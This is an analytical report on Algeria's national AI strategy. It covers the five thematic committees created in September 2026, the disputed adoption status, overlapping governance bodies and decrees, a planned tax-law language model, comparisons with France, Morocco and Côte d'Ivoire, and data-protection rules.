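# Algeria's five committees for carrying out its national AI strategy

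## What Algeria decided in September 2026 and the strategy behind it

On 8 September 2026 Kamel Baddari, Algeria's minister of higher education and scientific research, met representatives of the other ministries and set up five thematic committees to carry out the country's national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI), a plan that runs to 2030. Each committee is responsible for one part of the strategy. Baddari announced the decision in a post on Facebook, and the Algerian press passed it on the same afternoon. Ennahar's reporter بن طاهر (2026), in *تعليم عالي.. تكوين 50 ألف مختص في مجال الذكاء الإصطناعي*, listed the committees from the post:

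- data and infrastructure
- funding
- large language models
- a doctorate in AI
- continuing training in AI

About 15 minutes later, the newspaper Echorouk published a shorter account, *إنشاء مركز بحث وتكوين 50 ألف مختص في الذكاء الاصطناعي* (صرّاح, 2026), which gave the number of committees but not their names. Both reporters worked from the same Facebook post, so their accounts count as one source. The ministry used four of the five names again in October, so those four are fairly reliable. The end of this section discusses the problem with the fifth.

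Baddari also announced in his post a national research centre for AI and data. The short-term programme he described includes a tax management system that uses AI and an Algerian "multi-sector system" for spreading the use of AI tools. Algeria is to train 50,000 AI specialists by 2030, and research projects are to start under the PNR (*programme national de recherche*), the state programme that funds research on national priorities.

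Of these items, only the committees were set up at the meeting, in the sense that the minister named them. Neither newspaper reported their chairs, members or deadlines. The other items were still intentions, and the ministry was only preparing to launch the PNR projects. The word "system" could mean a piece of software, a shared platform or an administrative arrangement. The tax project had changed by October, when the ministry described a language model for Algerian tax law. That model might be part of the September system or a replacement for it.

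### The vocabulary of the third committee

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. If it does this well enough, it can answer questions and draft documents. The model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that store what it has learned, and most current models have billions of them.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets customers send in questions over the internet. A tax authority that uses an open-weight model can keep taxpayers' files on its own machines.

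Those machines need graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images, but most AI models are now trained and run on them.

The committees can't work separately. The language-model committee needs GPUs and usable documents, the data and infrastructure committee is responsible for both, and that committee can't buy anything until the funding committee has found the money.

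### How the strategy came about

The higher education ministry developed a first AI strategy in 2019, according to Middle East AI News' *Algerian PM reviews AI strategy status, Dzair portal launch* (2026). A substantial revision in 2024 gave the strategy six pillars, and around the same time Algeria set up an AI council to advise the government.

The fullest official description of the revised strategy is a paper that Algeria sent to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development in November 2025 (Algeria, 2025). UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, published it. The paper credits the strategy to a National Scientific Council on Artificial Intelligence, which the higher education ministry and the ministry for start-ups founded jointly. Officials unveiled the strategy in December 2024 at the African Startup Conference in Algiers.

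According to Algeria's summary, the strategy would build up digital infrastructure, especially data centres, and introduce a modern regulatory framework. Public bodies would collect and manage data better and gradually open some strategic datasets, under controls that protect national sovereignty. The strategy also includes commitments on skills, start-ups and ethics, particularly privacy and citizens' rights, and aims to make Algeria a regional hub for AI.

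In the paper, Algeria conceded that its digital infrastructure was still being consolidated, that its data were "limited and fragmented" and that it had too few qualified people. It also complained that technical and economic barriers sometimes cut it off from foreign AI platforms, and gave this as a reason to promote local solutions. The committees of September 2026 seem to match these obstacles. One deals with data and infrastructure, two deal with people, and the language-model committee addresses the complaint about foreign platforms. The funding committee has to pay for all of this work.

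The strategy's reported target for AI's share of GDP is doubtful. AlgeriaTech (2026), a trade site that covers the country's technology sector, reported a commitment that AI would contribute 7% of GDP by 2027. The site tied the figure to a forecast that Algeria's AI market will grow from $498.9 million in 2025 to $1.69 billion by 2030. But Algeria's GDP is well above $200 billion, so 7% of it is at least $14 billion, roughly eight times the market forecast for 2030, three years after the target date. Perhaps the target counts all the output that AI touches, or perhaps it was misreported. Baddari's September post, as the two newspapers relayed it, did not include the target.

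### Has the government adopted it?

This ought to be a simple question, and the sources give at least three answers.

AlgeriaTech reported in April 2026 that the National AI Council had formally adopted the strategy on 8 December 2024. But eleven months after that date, Algeria told the UN that the strategy was "currently in the process of adoption". When asked in the UN questionnaire whether it had adopted an AI strategy, Algeria replied that it had "formulated and presented" one, which does not clearly confirm adoption.

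Prime Minister Sifi Ghrieb chaired a government meeting on the strategy on 25 May 2026. In the official statement, which Algerian Radio's *Government Meeting* (2026) reproduces in full, his office called the strategy a draft and promised action plans "following its adoption by the Council of Ministers". Saada (2026), in *Government Reviews National Artificial Intelligence Strategy as Algeria Accelerates Digital Transformation Agenda*, also reported a review of a draft.

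Other outlets overstated the outcome of the same meeting. Middle East AI News described the strategy as already "in active implementation". In a second article, AlgeriaTech (2026) reported that the Council of Ministers had adopted the strategy that day, that it was now legally binding, and that procurement offices had to align their purchases with its pillars. This contradicts both the official statement and the site's earlier article.

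The mistake probably arose because the article has Ghrieb chairing the Council of Ministers. In Algeria the president chairs that council, and the prime minister chairs government meetings, where ministers discuss a text before it goes to the president. AlgeriaTech seems to have confused the two bodies, so its advice to technology firms about binding procurement duties is unfounded.

So the official statement is the source to trust for May. The December 2024 date is also consistent with it if "adopted" meant only that the expert council had approved its own text.

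That leaves the months after May. If the president's council took up the strategy in the summer, its communiqués are where one would expect to see it, and three sessions can be checked at least by topic:

- 7 June. Algerian Radio's *Full Text of the Communiqué of the Council of Ministers* (2026) has mining, the summer season and the import and distribution of sheep for Eid as the main subjects.
- 21 June. The agenda in Algerian Radio's *President Tebboune Chairs Council of Ministers Meeting Addressing Digitalization, Transport, and Antiquities* (2026) had five items: the national portal for digital services, firefighting, a railway, a scientific council for Algerians abroad and an antiquities authority. The topics in Algerian Radio's *Full Communiqué of the Council of Ministers Meeting* (2026), from the following day, match.
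- 12 July. The complete text in Algerian Radio's *Council of Ministers Meeting Communique* (2026) covers the digital portal again, agreements with Niger and Chad, start-ups, the travel allowance for tourists, and tourism.

The AI strategy is not among these subjects. Its absence is more notable because ministers had reviewed it at the same May meeting as the digital portal, which went before the president within four weeks and again three weeks later. The strategy may also have gone before the president, since the Council met on other dates and the June summaries name only the main topics.

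No decree adopting the strategy has been found, nor has an official published text of it. A search of the *Journal officiel*, the gazette in which Algeria publishes its decrees, for the second half of 2026 would settle the matter. The only decree the ministry mentioned in October was a draft concerning an AI research programme, not the strategy.

Since August the ministry has acted as if the strategy were already approved. ITWeb's *Algeria launches public service AI* reported Baddari's view that the strategy had moved from policy formulation to execution. Either the Council of Ministers approved the text with little publicity, or the ministry started work before the approval arrived. The difference may matter little to the committees, because a minister can convene working groups without a decree, but it matters more to anyone who wants to hold them accountable. Without a published text,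 there is no authoritative list of targets, and even the wording of the six pillars has to come from the trade press.

### The roadmap of 5 August

Five weeks before he created the committees, Baddari chaired a similar meeting, at which ministries and national bodies agreed on a roadmap. Elbilad's *وزير التعليم العالي يترأس أعمال الاجتماع التنسيقي الأول المخصص لتنفيذ الخطة الاستراتجية* and, in English, Saada's *Kamel Baddari Launches Implementation of Algeria's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) give its main points.

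The roadmap has six parts. The state is to develop sovereign, open-source AI models for government use. Computing centres are to supply high-performance computing (many processors working together on one large calculation) so that research centres and start-ups can train models inside the country. Universities are to help run intensive courses in data analysis and generative AI. A research centre, with specialised units around it, is to move results from laboratories into industry. Secure national data centres are to process and store administrative and public data. The last part is a commitment to ethical and trustworthy use of AI.

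A "sovereign" model can mean one that the state runs on its own computers, one that it trained from scratch, or one that merely keeps its data in the country. In the roadmap, the word seems to mean control over where training happens and where data are stored. Elbilad reported nothing that would rule out starting from a foreign model that is free to download. Algeria's UN paper had leaned toward that approach. It discussed combining pre-trained models with further training on local data, and gave Meta's Llama 2 as an example of an open-source option.

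Strictly speaking, Llama 2 is an open-weight model. Meta published the weights under a licence with conditions and did not publish the training data. A strictly open-source release would also include the code and enough information about the data for others to rebuild the system. Saada referred simply to "open" models. The ministry's commitment could mean either that officials will use models they can download or, much more ambitiously, that Algeria will release its own models for others to inspect.

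Most items in the roadmap match a decision made in September. The first committee took on computing and data, and the third took on the models. The research centre came up again only as an announcement, and no committee was given ethical use. The September decisions also included three things that reports of the August meeting had not mentioned: a committee for funding, a number for the training target, and a specific first use of AI, in taxation.

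The August meeting also created a joint monitoring committee to track the roadmap against a set timetable, which neither outlet gave. It is unclear how it relates to the five committees, which may now report to it or may have replaced it.

### Six pillars, five committees

According to بن طاهر, the ministry drew up the committees along the strategy's "main axes", so the committees should match the pillars to some extent. The table uses the committees of 8 September and the pillars as worded by Middle East AI News.

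| Pillar of the strategy | Committee that covers it | Has its own committee? |
|---|---|---|
| Research and innovation | AI doctorate, in part | No |
| Skills | AI doctorate; continuing training | Yes, two |
| Infrastructure | Data and infrastructure | Yes |
| AI ecosystem | Funding, in part | In part |
| Regulatory framework | Data and infrastructure, for data rules only | No |
| Priority sectors | None | No |

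No committee covers regulation or the priority sectors. Research is only partly covered, because a doctorate trains researchers without setting their research topics. The ministry seems to be handling that through the research centre and the PNR, outside the committees. Funding is marked "in part" because that committee reported at the October meeting that it was working with companies on a joint fund. The language-model committee has no row because none of the six pillars is about building models.

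The committees seem to be based on the three "structural axes" that the prime minister's office named in its May statement, which were data, digital infrastructure and human skills, rather than on the six pillars, which the statement did not mention. This is my guess, and a poor substitute for the text of the strategy. The first committee covers data and digital infrastructure, and the doctorate and training committees cover human skills. Funding and language models are additions to the three axes. AlgeriaTech has also written of "three operational pillars", so press coverage mixes the two lists.

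If an April 2026 assessment by the trade site AlgeriaTech is right, the ministry has put its committees where work was already progressing and given none to the pillars that were behind. AlgeriaTech judged that infrastructure, skills and investment were showing results, while research output, regulation and use in the priority sectors had mostly not gone beyond plans. The government had not publicly tabled a draft law on AI, and the site could find no visible AI programme in agriculture, which employs about a quarter of the workforce. This is only one source, however, and it has made basic factual errors.

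Sources disagree on the priority sectors. Middle East AI News lists health, agriculture and energy. AlgeriaTech listed agriculture, healthcare and cybersecurity in April, then health, energy and agriculture after the May meeting. None of these lists includes taxation, the area of the language-model committee's first project.

### Two first meetings

The dates of the meetings, with the names that officials or the press gave them, run as follows.

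| Date (2026) | Meeting | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May | Government meeting | Review of the draft strategy |
| 5 August | "First" coordination meeting | Roadmap and monitoring committee |
| 8 September | "First" coordination meeting | Five thematic committees |
| Unknown | Second, third and fourth meetings | Unknown |
| 20 October | "Fifth" multisectoral meeting | Progress reports from committees |

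Elbilad and Saada both called the August meeting the first. بن طاهر and صرّاح both called the September meeting the first, and neither mentioned August. The best explanation is probably that somebody in the minister's office reused the August announcement. The opening sentences in Elbilad and Ennahar are nearly identical and even omit the same letter from the Arabic word for "strategic" or "strategy", though that mistake is common and doesn't prove much. The ministry may instead have started a new count in September, once the work had moved from a general plan to committees.

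It is unclear from the October numbering whether the count of meetings began in August or September. L'Expression's *Enseignement supérieur* carried the ministry's communiqué on the 20 October meeting, which the ministry called the fifth. If the count began in September, the ministries met five times in six weeks, about every ten days. If it began in August, the September meeting was the second and the later ones came about every two weeks. Either pace is plausible for a ministry trying to move quickly. Reports of the second, third and fourth meetings are hard to find under either count, as are reports of a sixth by early December.

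At at least one other gathering in the autumn, Baddari brought companies together to work on an "executive roadmap" to 2030, Le Courrier d'Algérie's *POUR L'ÉLABORATION D'UNE FEUILLE DE ROUTE EXÉCUTIVE À L'HORIZON 2030* reported on 21 October. The ministries had already agreed on a roadmap in August, so this is either a more detailed version or a separate document for business.

### What happened to continuing training?

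In the October communiqué, the ministry covered reports from the committees on data and infrastructure, funding, language models and the doctorate. The fifth committee it listed was for international cooperation on AI applications, and was coordinating with the foreign ministry to benefit from international AI initiatives. The ministry did not list a committee on continuing training or explain its absence.

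A change of name is the least likely explanation, because organising courses has almost nothing in common with working with diplomats. The ministry may have replaced the training committee, keeping the total at five and perhaps moving the training work to another body. It may equally have added a sixth committee, while the training committee had nothing to present that day. L'Expression quoted the ministry on "thematic committees" without a number, so the quotation doesn't settle which happened. A mention in the communiqué doesn't show that a body is one of the committees either, since a research network for AI presented its plans at the same meeting, and the list of committees there may be incomplete.

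On the evidence available in early December 2026, the international cooperation committee is no more likely to have replaced the continuing training committee than to have been added as a sixth. Four committees appear under the same names in both September and October. The continuing training committee appears only in the September announcement, and the international cooperation committee appears only in a single later progress report. A membership list or another communiqué in which the training committee reports would settle the question.

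## Who is responsible for what

Algeria now has either five or six thematic committees, which seem to be working groups that prepare proposals for others to approve. No known decree gives them money or authority over a ministry. If the data and infrastructure committee writes a plan, someone else has to sign it, pay for it and get the rest of the administration to follow it.

The higher education ministry leads the AI strategy, but much of the equipment for running AI in government offices is outside its control. The High Commission for Digitalisation, which leads the state's move to digital services, oversees national data centres and, since November 2026, an agency whose job includes developing AI software. No published rule divides the work between the ministry and the High Commission.

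### How a decision gets made

The ministry hasn't published a procedure, but its communiqué on the October meeting, which L'Expression carried, contains two examples to work from.

A network of AI researchers presented the outline of a draft executive decree that would create an AI research programme under the PNR. The researchers can write the text and Baddari can sponsor it, but in Algeria the prime minister signs executive decrees, so the programme won't exist until Prime Minister Ghrieb signs this one.

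Assigning the work on the language model for tax law took fewer steps. The committee divided the tasks among the participants, who include representatives of the tax directorate (*Direction générale des impôts*), and the ministry mentioned no decree. This arrangement depends on everybody agreeing, because Baddari couldn't order the tax directorate, which belongs to the finance ministry, to use a finished model it disliked.

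Most likely, a committee drafts a proposal, the multisectoral meeting discusses it, and the ministries concerned either carry it out voluntarily or ask the prime minister or the president for a binding text. It is less clear what happens when two ministries disagree.

The monitoring committee from August might be able to settle such disputes, but Elbilad described its job as only monitoring progress. L'Expression's *l'Algérie s'ouvre les portes du futur*, published on 23 August, described an interministerial commission that would also coordinate the work and make training, research, infrastructure and support for innovation fit together. A body with that broader job may be able to tell a ministry to change course, rather than only report that it is late. Neither newspaper cited a decree, named a chair or listed the members.

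A "national committee" for implementing the strategy was also mentioned in October. It may be the monitoring committee under another name, or the multisectoral meeting itself. Without a founding text there is no way to tell, and the name alone is not enough reason to count it as another institution.

### The expert council and the ministry for start-ups

The National AI Council's past role is clearer than its current one. It seems to be the same body as the National Scientific Council, which Algeria's UN paper credits with the strategy. L'Expression reported in August that the council's members include Algerian experts living abroad.

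The council's powers appear to be advisory. Réveil d'Algérie's *Installation du Conseil national de l'intelligence artificielle* mentions no decree, powers or budget for it. The ministry didn't mention the council in its October communiqué, so the people who wrote the strategy may have little to do with carrying it out. They may still sit on the committees as individuals, but outsiders can't tell because the membership lists are unpublished.

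The ministry for the knowledge economy and start-ups is absent from the October communiqué too. This is a little surprising, because the funding committee was talking to companies about a joint fund. The ministry probably sends someone to the meetings, but its formal role in the strategy, beyond helping to found the council, is unknown.

### The High Commission and its new agencies

The High Commission dates from 2023, and its head, Meriem Benmouloud, has the rank of minister. Its own strategy, "Digital Algeria 2030", aims to train 500,000 specialists in information and communications technology, connect all public institutions and raise the digital economy to 20% of GDP (Njoya, 2025, *Algeria Appoints Expert Panel to Accelerate Digital Overhaul*). The AI strategy has the same end date and a target of 50,000 AI specialists. Nobody has explained whether the 50,000 count towards the 500,000.

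The High Commission also has a scientific and technical committee, which Benmouloud launched in October 2025. Its 15 members include specialists in AI, mathematics, economics and financial systems, and three are from the Algerian diaspora. They make recommendations, study technological trends and review draft laws and regulations on digitalisation. Like the National AI Council, the committee is only advisory. If the government ever drafts an AI law, both bodies would have a reasonable claim to review it.

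The High Commission and the ministry haven't always described the AI strategy the same way. On 19 July 2026, Benmouloud spoke of it as something Algeria was still drawing up, according to *Benmouloud affirme depuis Shanghai que le pays sera un partenaire actif* (2026), allAfrica's reprint of a report by the state news agency APS. Her remark is further evidence that the strategy was not yet final in mid-July. Seventeen days later, Baddari chaired the meeting that began carrying it out.

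The High Commission's position became much stronger in November. On the 27th it announced three bodies under its supervision, and allAfrica's *Trois organismes nationaux au service d'un système numérique intégré et durable* (2026) gives the decree numbers. All three are presidential decrees and appear in issue 81 of the *Journal officiel*. Echorouk gives the dates they were signed.

The National Agency for the Development of Data Centres (decree 26-362, 15 November) is to build, run, modernise and maintain the data centres that the High Commission assigns to it, including infrastructure dedicated to AI (article 5). It must also keep the centres available and secure, as L'Expression's *Les centres de données et les systèmes d'informations confiés à 2 agences* reported.

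The National Agency for the Development of Information Systems and Digital Solutions (decree 26-363, also 15 November) is to develop basic software, operating systems and AI applications, according to the APS report. L'Expression's summary lists "reference solutions" instead of AI. The agency could become very influential if that term means products that other public bodies should normally adopt, but it may only mean models for others to copy.

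The National Authority for Electronic Certification (decree 26-359, 10 November) regulates, supervises and develops trust services, which let people check, for example, that an electronic signature is genuine. The president may have reorganised an existing body and moved it under the High Commission, since the decree's title, as APS gives it, refers to how the authority is organised and operates. Echorouk, however, presented the authority as new.

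None of these reports gives a budget, staff size or director for any of the three agencies. Their first funding may come through the High Commission's own allocation, because the 2027 budget was probably already before parliament by mid-November.

In its communiqué, the High Commission placed the new bodies within the national strategy for digital transformation. It did not mention the AI strategy or the thematic committees, at least in the APS report. The omission may be unimportant, but it could also mean that two parts of the state are planning AI infrastructure separately. The dates make this a real worry. On 20 October the data and infrastructure committee presented a plan for acquiring infrastructure. Less than four weeks later, the president put an agency that the ministry doesn't supervise in charge of building and running AI data centres.

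The table compares the bodies. It has no budget column because no report gives an AI budget for any of them.

| Body | Legal basis | Reported role |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Higher Education | Ordinary ministerial powers; no specific AI mandate reported | Chairs the meetings; created the committees |
| Thematic committees | Minister's announcement | Draft plans and divide up tasks |
| Monitoring committee | No decree reported | Tracks the roadmap; perhaps coordinates ministries |
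| "National committee" | No decree reported | Implementation, without further detail |
| National AI Council | Founded by two ministries; no decree reported | Wrote the strategy; advises |
| Ministry of Knowledge Economy | Ordinary ministerial powers | Start-ups; co-founded the council |
| High Commission for Digitalisation | Dates from 2023; founding text not cited in the coverage | Leads digital transformation; supervises the three bodies below |
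| Its scientific committee | Launched October 2025; text not cited in the coverage | Advises; reviews draft laws |
| Data-centre agency | Presidential decree 26-362 | Builds and runs data centres, including for AI |
| Information-systems agency | Presidential decree 26-363 | Develops basic software and AI applications |
| Electronic certification authority | Presidential decree 26-359 | Regulates and supervises trust services |

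The bodies with the strongest legal basis are outside the AI strategy. If a committee and an agency claim the same task, the agency can cite a decree to support its claim. The committees can still be useful, since plenty of government work gets done by people who agree to do it.

Benmouloud said in Shanghai that Algeria was ready to pass a law on digitalisation, covering open data and open-source software. Such a law would be a good place to define who is responsible for what, but nothing in her reported remarks suggests that it will.

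### One case: an AI system at the tax authority

Suppose the tax directorate wants a system that helps its officers check a company's file and draft a reply. The model due in February 2027 is to deal with tax law, whose texts are public. This system would go further by using company files, which are confidential and raise most of the hard questions about responsibility.

Approval for a tax assistant would probably come from the tax directorate, or the finance minister above it, because they decide how tax officers work. The language-model committee can deliver a model but has no reported power to put one into service. The information-systems agency might also want a say, particularly if it is building a general assistant for the administration and would rather not have a separate one for tax. There is no reported procedure for checking AI systems and issuing permits. The closest thing is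 decree 25-320, which, as AlgeriaTech describes it, allows public bodies to share data only through secure, approved channels. A university team therefore couldn't simply receive a copy of the taxpayers' files.

There are at least three options for hosting the tax-law system. One is to use the equipment for the project, all of which the higher education ministry said in October was available, though it didn't say where. The system could also run on the tax directorate's own machines or in a national data centre. The data centre would fit the August roadmap best.

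The High Commission has been preparing a data centre at Blida, south-west of Algiers. The centre obtained a "Tier III Design" certificate from the Uptime Institute, which rates data centres, according to allAfrica's *Le deuxième Centre national de données à Blida obtient la certification internationale* (2026). Tier III means staff can service any part of the power and cooling systems without shutting down the computers. A design certificate covers the plans, and the institute certifies the finished building separately. The certificate doesn't show that the centre has GPUs or room for the tax directorate.

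If the tax system went to Blida, the data-centre agency would run the site only if the High Commission assigned the site to it. The agency, which is under the High Commission, would then host a model that a committee under the higher education ministry built for a directorate under the finance ministry.

The development equipment has already been paid for, presumably by the higher education ministry, and the funding committee's first estimates concern the purchase of infrastructure. No published document assigns the system's running costs, which include electricity, replacement chips, and staff to update it whenever a new finance act changes the tax rules. The finance ministry would be the obvious payer as the system's user, but it might reasonably question why it should pay to maintain something another ministry designed.

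The tax directorate has to answer to taxpayers for a wrong assessment. An officer sends out the assessment in the directorate's name, and the company that receives it has no dealings with the people who trained the model.

Within the state, responsibility depends on what went wrong. If someone breaks into the servers, the data-centre agency is responsible for the site's security, and the tax authority also has duties. Decree 26-07 of January 2026, as summarised by AlgeriaTech, requires public institutions to have cybersecurity units, which the national information-security agency coordinates. If the system uses last year's tax rate, the fault could lie with the directorate for not supplying the new text or with the builders for not loading it. If the model gives a wrong answer from a correct text, a committee is responsible, but it may have stopped meeting by then.

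This last gap is the most serious, but it is fairly easy to close without reorganising the government. Before delivery, the tax directorate could put one official in charge of the system, with the power to switch it off, and sign an agreement with the builders and the host on repairs, updates and costs. No such agreement had been reported by early December.

### One ministry, a dedicated minister or a central coordinator

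Algeria's present arrangement has advantages that may not be clear from the map above. A minister can set up committees quickly, without a law or a new budget line. The higher education ministry also supervises the universities, where many of the country's AI researchers work, and two of the original five committees deal with education. Six weeks after the committees were formed, the tax directorate's representatives had a share of the work on a project with a delivery date. A new central authority would probably still have been getting set up at that point.

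One ministry can't easily change how the others work. France provides the best evidence on this, because its auditors have examined a national AI strategy over several years. For *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), the Cour des comptes, France's public audit court, investigated about twenty public bodies and interviewed some fifty people.

The auditors found that the first phase, from 2018 to 2022, cost the state about €1.3 billion, that the many actors steering it interacted in complicated ways, and that spending was tracked unevenly. The government then started a second phase without evaluating the first. It planned €1.1 billion for 2023 to 2025, a third less than it had announced, and had used only 35% of that by the end of June 2025. The auditors attributed the low spending to the slow start of most schemes. They judged that governance had remained complex,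 but also found some examples of successful coordination.

France's results were very uneven. Research did well, and France rose from thirteenth to fifth place in one international AI index between September 2024 and September 2025. But the use of AI in the public administration was "very disappointing", and the administration as a whole had fallen behind. Coordination alone may not explain this, since the strategy's second phase hadn't made the administration a priority. The pattern should still worry Algeria, because a strategy that grows out of research policy tends to be good at research, while Algeria's first application is meant for public administration, in a tax office.

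A year after the audit, France moved towards a central coordinator. A decree of 26 November 2026 replaces its interministerial digital directorate with Ariane, an authority for AI and digital systems in the state, from 1 January 2027. Ariane is to improve the services that public bodies share and prevent waste, according to Telecompaper's *French govt establishes new authority for AI and digital systems*. It can also make its tools compulsory for ministries, which can get only temporary exemptions and must give reasons for them, according to *Ariane succède à la DINUM* (2026) by the French IT consultancy SFEIR.

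The best argument for a central coordinator is that the state pays for the same work many times if every ministry builds its own assistant. A coordinator who can only hold meetings won't prevent this. But one with more power could make a bad tool compulsory everywhere, chosen by people with no experience of the ministries' daily work. Ariane hasn't started work, so there are no results to judge it by.

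Morocco opted for a dedicated AI minister in October 2026. Before that, AI was part of a wider portfolio. Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, the minister delegate for digital transition and administrative reform, attended the opening of the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance in July, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni participe au Dialogue mondial de Genève* (2026). The case for a dedicated minister is mostly political. Such a minister sits in government, can ask for a budget, and is one identifiable person for parliament and the press to question. Nobody in Algeria quite fits this description, since Baddari also runs the universities.

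It is too early to say whether the Moroccan post improves coordination. In Le Matin's *Rahhou détaille les grands chantiers de l'intelligence artificielle au Maroc* (2026), from mid-November, Ahmed Rahhou described plans for the country's main AI projects and its ambition to take an active part in developing the technology. A separate post can also create a new boundary between ministers, because an AI minister who doesn't control administrative reform has to ask a colleague for access to the systems that need improving.

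Côte d'Ivoire's experience suggests that the choice of structure may matter less than what its members must produce. Prime Minister Robert Beugré Mambé opened a national AI conference in September 2026 by asking for a portfolio of priority projects, the conditions for their success, a national roadmap with a budget, and lasting involvement from business and researchers. Three days later, the participants had chosen 77 priority uses in areas such as public administration, farming, health and education, and signed a public-private pact. According to allAfrica's *Impact IA 2026* (2026), the digital minister, Djibril Ouattara, promised another meeting within three weeks to approve the roadmap.

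Seventy-seven priorities is a lot, and until each has an owner and funding, the list is closer to a collection of good ideas than a plan. The September report can't show how many were kept after the next meeting. The prime minister's request is still worth copying because it put the budget and the list of projects in the same document. Algeria, by contrast, has one application with a delivery date and no published list of what comes after it.

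For Algeria, dividing responsibility along existing lines looks better than any of the pure options. The higher education ministry could keep research and training, where it has authority and staff. The High Commission could take charge of the AI systems that officials use every day, since it already has the decrees and the data centres, and Benmouloud has the rank of minister. The prime minister would settle disputes between them. The main argument against this is that the High Commission's agencies are weeks old and have not produced results yet, and changing leadership now could delay the tax-law model. It would make sense to wait until that model is delivered before handing over.

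### What international cooperation could supply

Responsibility for Algeria's foreign relations on AI is divided in the same way. The cooperation committee and the foreign ministry hope to use international initiatives, which the higher education ministry didn't name in October. The two most likely candidates were under way before the committee existed, and Benmouloud represented Algeria in one of them.

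She went to Shanghai in July on behalf of President Tebboune and signed the agreement that creates a world organisation for AI cooperation, with Algeria as a founding member. In her account, the agreement's principles include a human-centred approach to AI, responsible innovation, help for countries to build skills, scientific and technological cooperation, and coordination under the UN Charter. She promised that Algeria would contribute to policies and standards and promote cooperation among countries of the global South.

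Earlier the same month, Algeria took part in the operational launch of the African AI Council, according to Le Courrier d'Algérie's *L'Algérie participe au lancement opérationnel du Conseil africain de l'IA*. No contribution or benefit for Algeria has been reported from the council either.

Memberships like these could let Algeria share test questions, methods and mistakes with other governments that are trying to make language models work on official documents in Arabic and French. Training places abroad would help the doctorate committee. So would access to foreign computing centres, although that doesn't fit well with the roadmap's aim of training models inside the country. Algerian tax specialists would still have to supply the content of the country's tax law and judge whether a model has read it correctly, because foreign partners can't.

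A deal with a company may bring results sooner than membership of an organisation. Côte d'Ivoire has a partnership with the French AI developer Mistral, and Ouattara has had to defend it against the worry that it weakens the country's independence. He argued that sovereignty means being able to understand, control and change the technology one uses, not being self-sufficient. This standard is demanding, because a government that rents a closed model can't change it. But it would let Algeria accept foreign help without giving up its aims. The cooperation committee could judge any offer by whether Algerian engineers could keep the system running, and alter it, after the partner has left.

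The committee could start modestly by publishing a list of what the other committees need from abroad and which body is asking for each item. At the moment the High Commission signs, the foreign ministry negotiates and a committee under the higher education ministry coordinates, so a foreign partner may not know whom to contact.

### No committee for safety, ethics or rights

None of the committees reported so far is devoted to safety, ethics or citizens' rights. Work that no one is assigned tends not to get done. Each committee has something else to deliver, and a team with four months to finish a model has reason to treat lengthy testing as a delay. The ministry's October communiqué is consistent with this concern, since it covered equipment, money, a delivery date, doctoral schools and diplomacy, but not testing, complaints or the protection of taxpayers.

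Defenders of the arrangement can reply that the August roadmap applies the principle of ethical and trustworthy use to all of the work, so every committee has to deal with it. This reply has merit, because a separate ethics committee often sees a project after the important choices have been made, and the engineers learn to think of safety as someone else's job. The people who choose the training documents for a tax model are better placed to prevent errors than a panel that meets once a month.

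Benmouloud's speech in Shanghai also supports the reply. She described the strategy as a way to guarantee safe, ethical and reliable technologies that protect data. Some protections exist outside the committees, such as the law on personal data and the cybersecurity units in public institutions.

But the reply depends on the roadmap being firm enough to bind anybody, and its wording is weak. According to Elbilad's Arabic summary, the participants agreed to *stress* the ethical and trustworthy use of "modern technologies". The summary attaches no task, deadline or responsible body to that phrase. The full roadmap may be more specific, but it hasn't been published.

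Data protection law governs how an authority handles personal information, and cybersecurity units deal with attacks. Neither covers a system that is secure and protects privacy but gives a taxpayer the wrong answer. Someone would have to decide how many wrong answers are acceptable, whether taxpayers should know that an officer used AI, and how they can get a human to review the decision.

A sixth or seventh committee might not solve this, especially if it had no more power than the others. It would probably be more effective to give one named person or body, separate from the people who have to meet the deadline, the right to stop a system from going into use. The High Commission's scientific committee has some of the expertise but can only advise. For the tax-law model, the natural choice is the tax directorate, which has to defend the results to taxpayers. Its representatives are already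 on the project to help build the model, according to the October communiqué, but it is unclear from the communiqué whether they may refuse it.

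## Governing and storing public data

At the October meeting, the data and infrastructure committee presented the outline of a plan for data governance and acquiring infrastructure, according to the ministry's communiqué in L'Expression. Data governance means the rules on who may hold, share, use and correct data, and who is responsible for it. The ministry didn't publish the outline, so outsiders can't tell which datasets it covers.

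The committee can build on an existing national data governance framework. Presidential decree 25-320 created it in December 2025, and Prime Minister Ghrieb launched it on 9 February 2026, according to Njoya's *Algeria Launches National Framework to Govern Public Data* (2026). The framework sets standards for collecting, storing, sharing and using public data, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Algeria launches national framework to govern public data* (2026). On the day of the launch, Benmouloud inaugurated a separate committee to monitor the framework, as reported in APS's *National committee installed to oversee implementation of national data governance system* (2026).

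Two committees, under two institutions, now work on governing public data. The AI committee would do best to build on the existing framework and add what model builders need, such as file formats and permission to train on the data, because a second inventory of the same datasets would waste months.

### The steps of a plan

A workable plan has eight steps, and their order matters.

1. List the datasets, with their contents, format, dates and location. Decree 25-320 already expects every public administration to keep such a catalogue, according to AlgeriaTech's *What Decree 25-320 Establishes*.
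2. Name an owner for each dataset. This should be an office small enough for someone to telephone, with the power to grant or refuse access.
3. Classify each dataset by the harm that a leak would do.
4. Settle the legal basis for reuse. A body may lawfully hold data and still have no right to train a model on them.
5. Clean the records and link those that belong together. Linking comes after the legal check because it can need a permit of its own.
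6. Set access rules, by task as well as by rank.
7. Log each use.
8. Correct errors, including in copies that other bodies have received.

If engineers clean data before the legal check and the data then fails, they can't use it and have probably made several copies. They may be tempted to clean first because they can do it without waiting for anyone.

### What the personal data law permits

Parliament passed Algeria's personal data law, Law 18-07, in 2018 and amended it in July 2025 through Law 25-11. Lawyers' summaries of the amended law mention no special rule for training AI models, but training almost certainly counts as "processing", because *Loi n° 18-07* (Journal officiel de la République algérienne, 2018) defines the term to include extracting, consulting, using and linking personal data. The law protects people rather than companies, but a company's tax file usually names directors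 and employees, and a sole trader's file is entirely about one person.

Article 7 normally requires a person's express consent, but it exempts tasks in the public interest and the exercise of official authority. DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Algeria* still lists these exceptions after the amendment. The tax directorate could therefore probably process files for a model without each taxpayer's consent.

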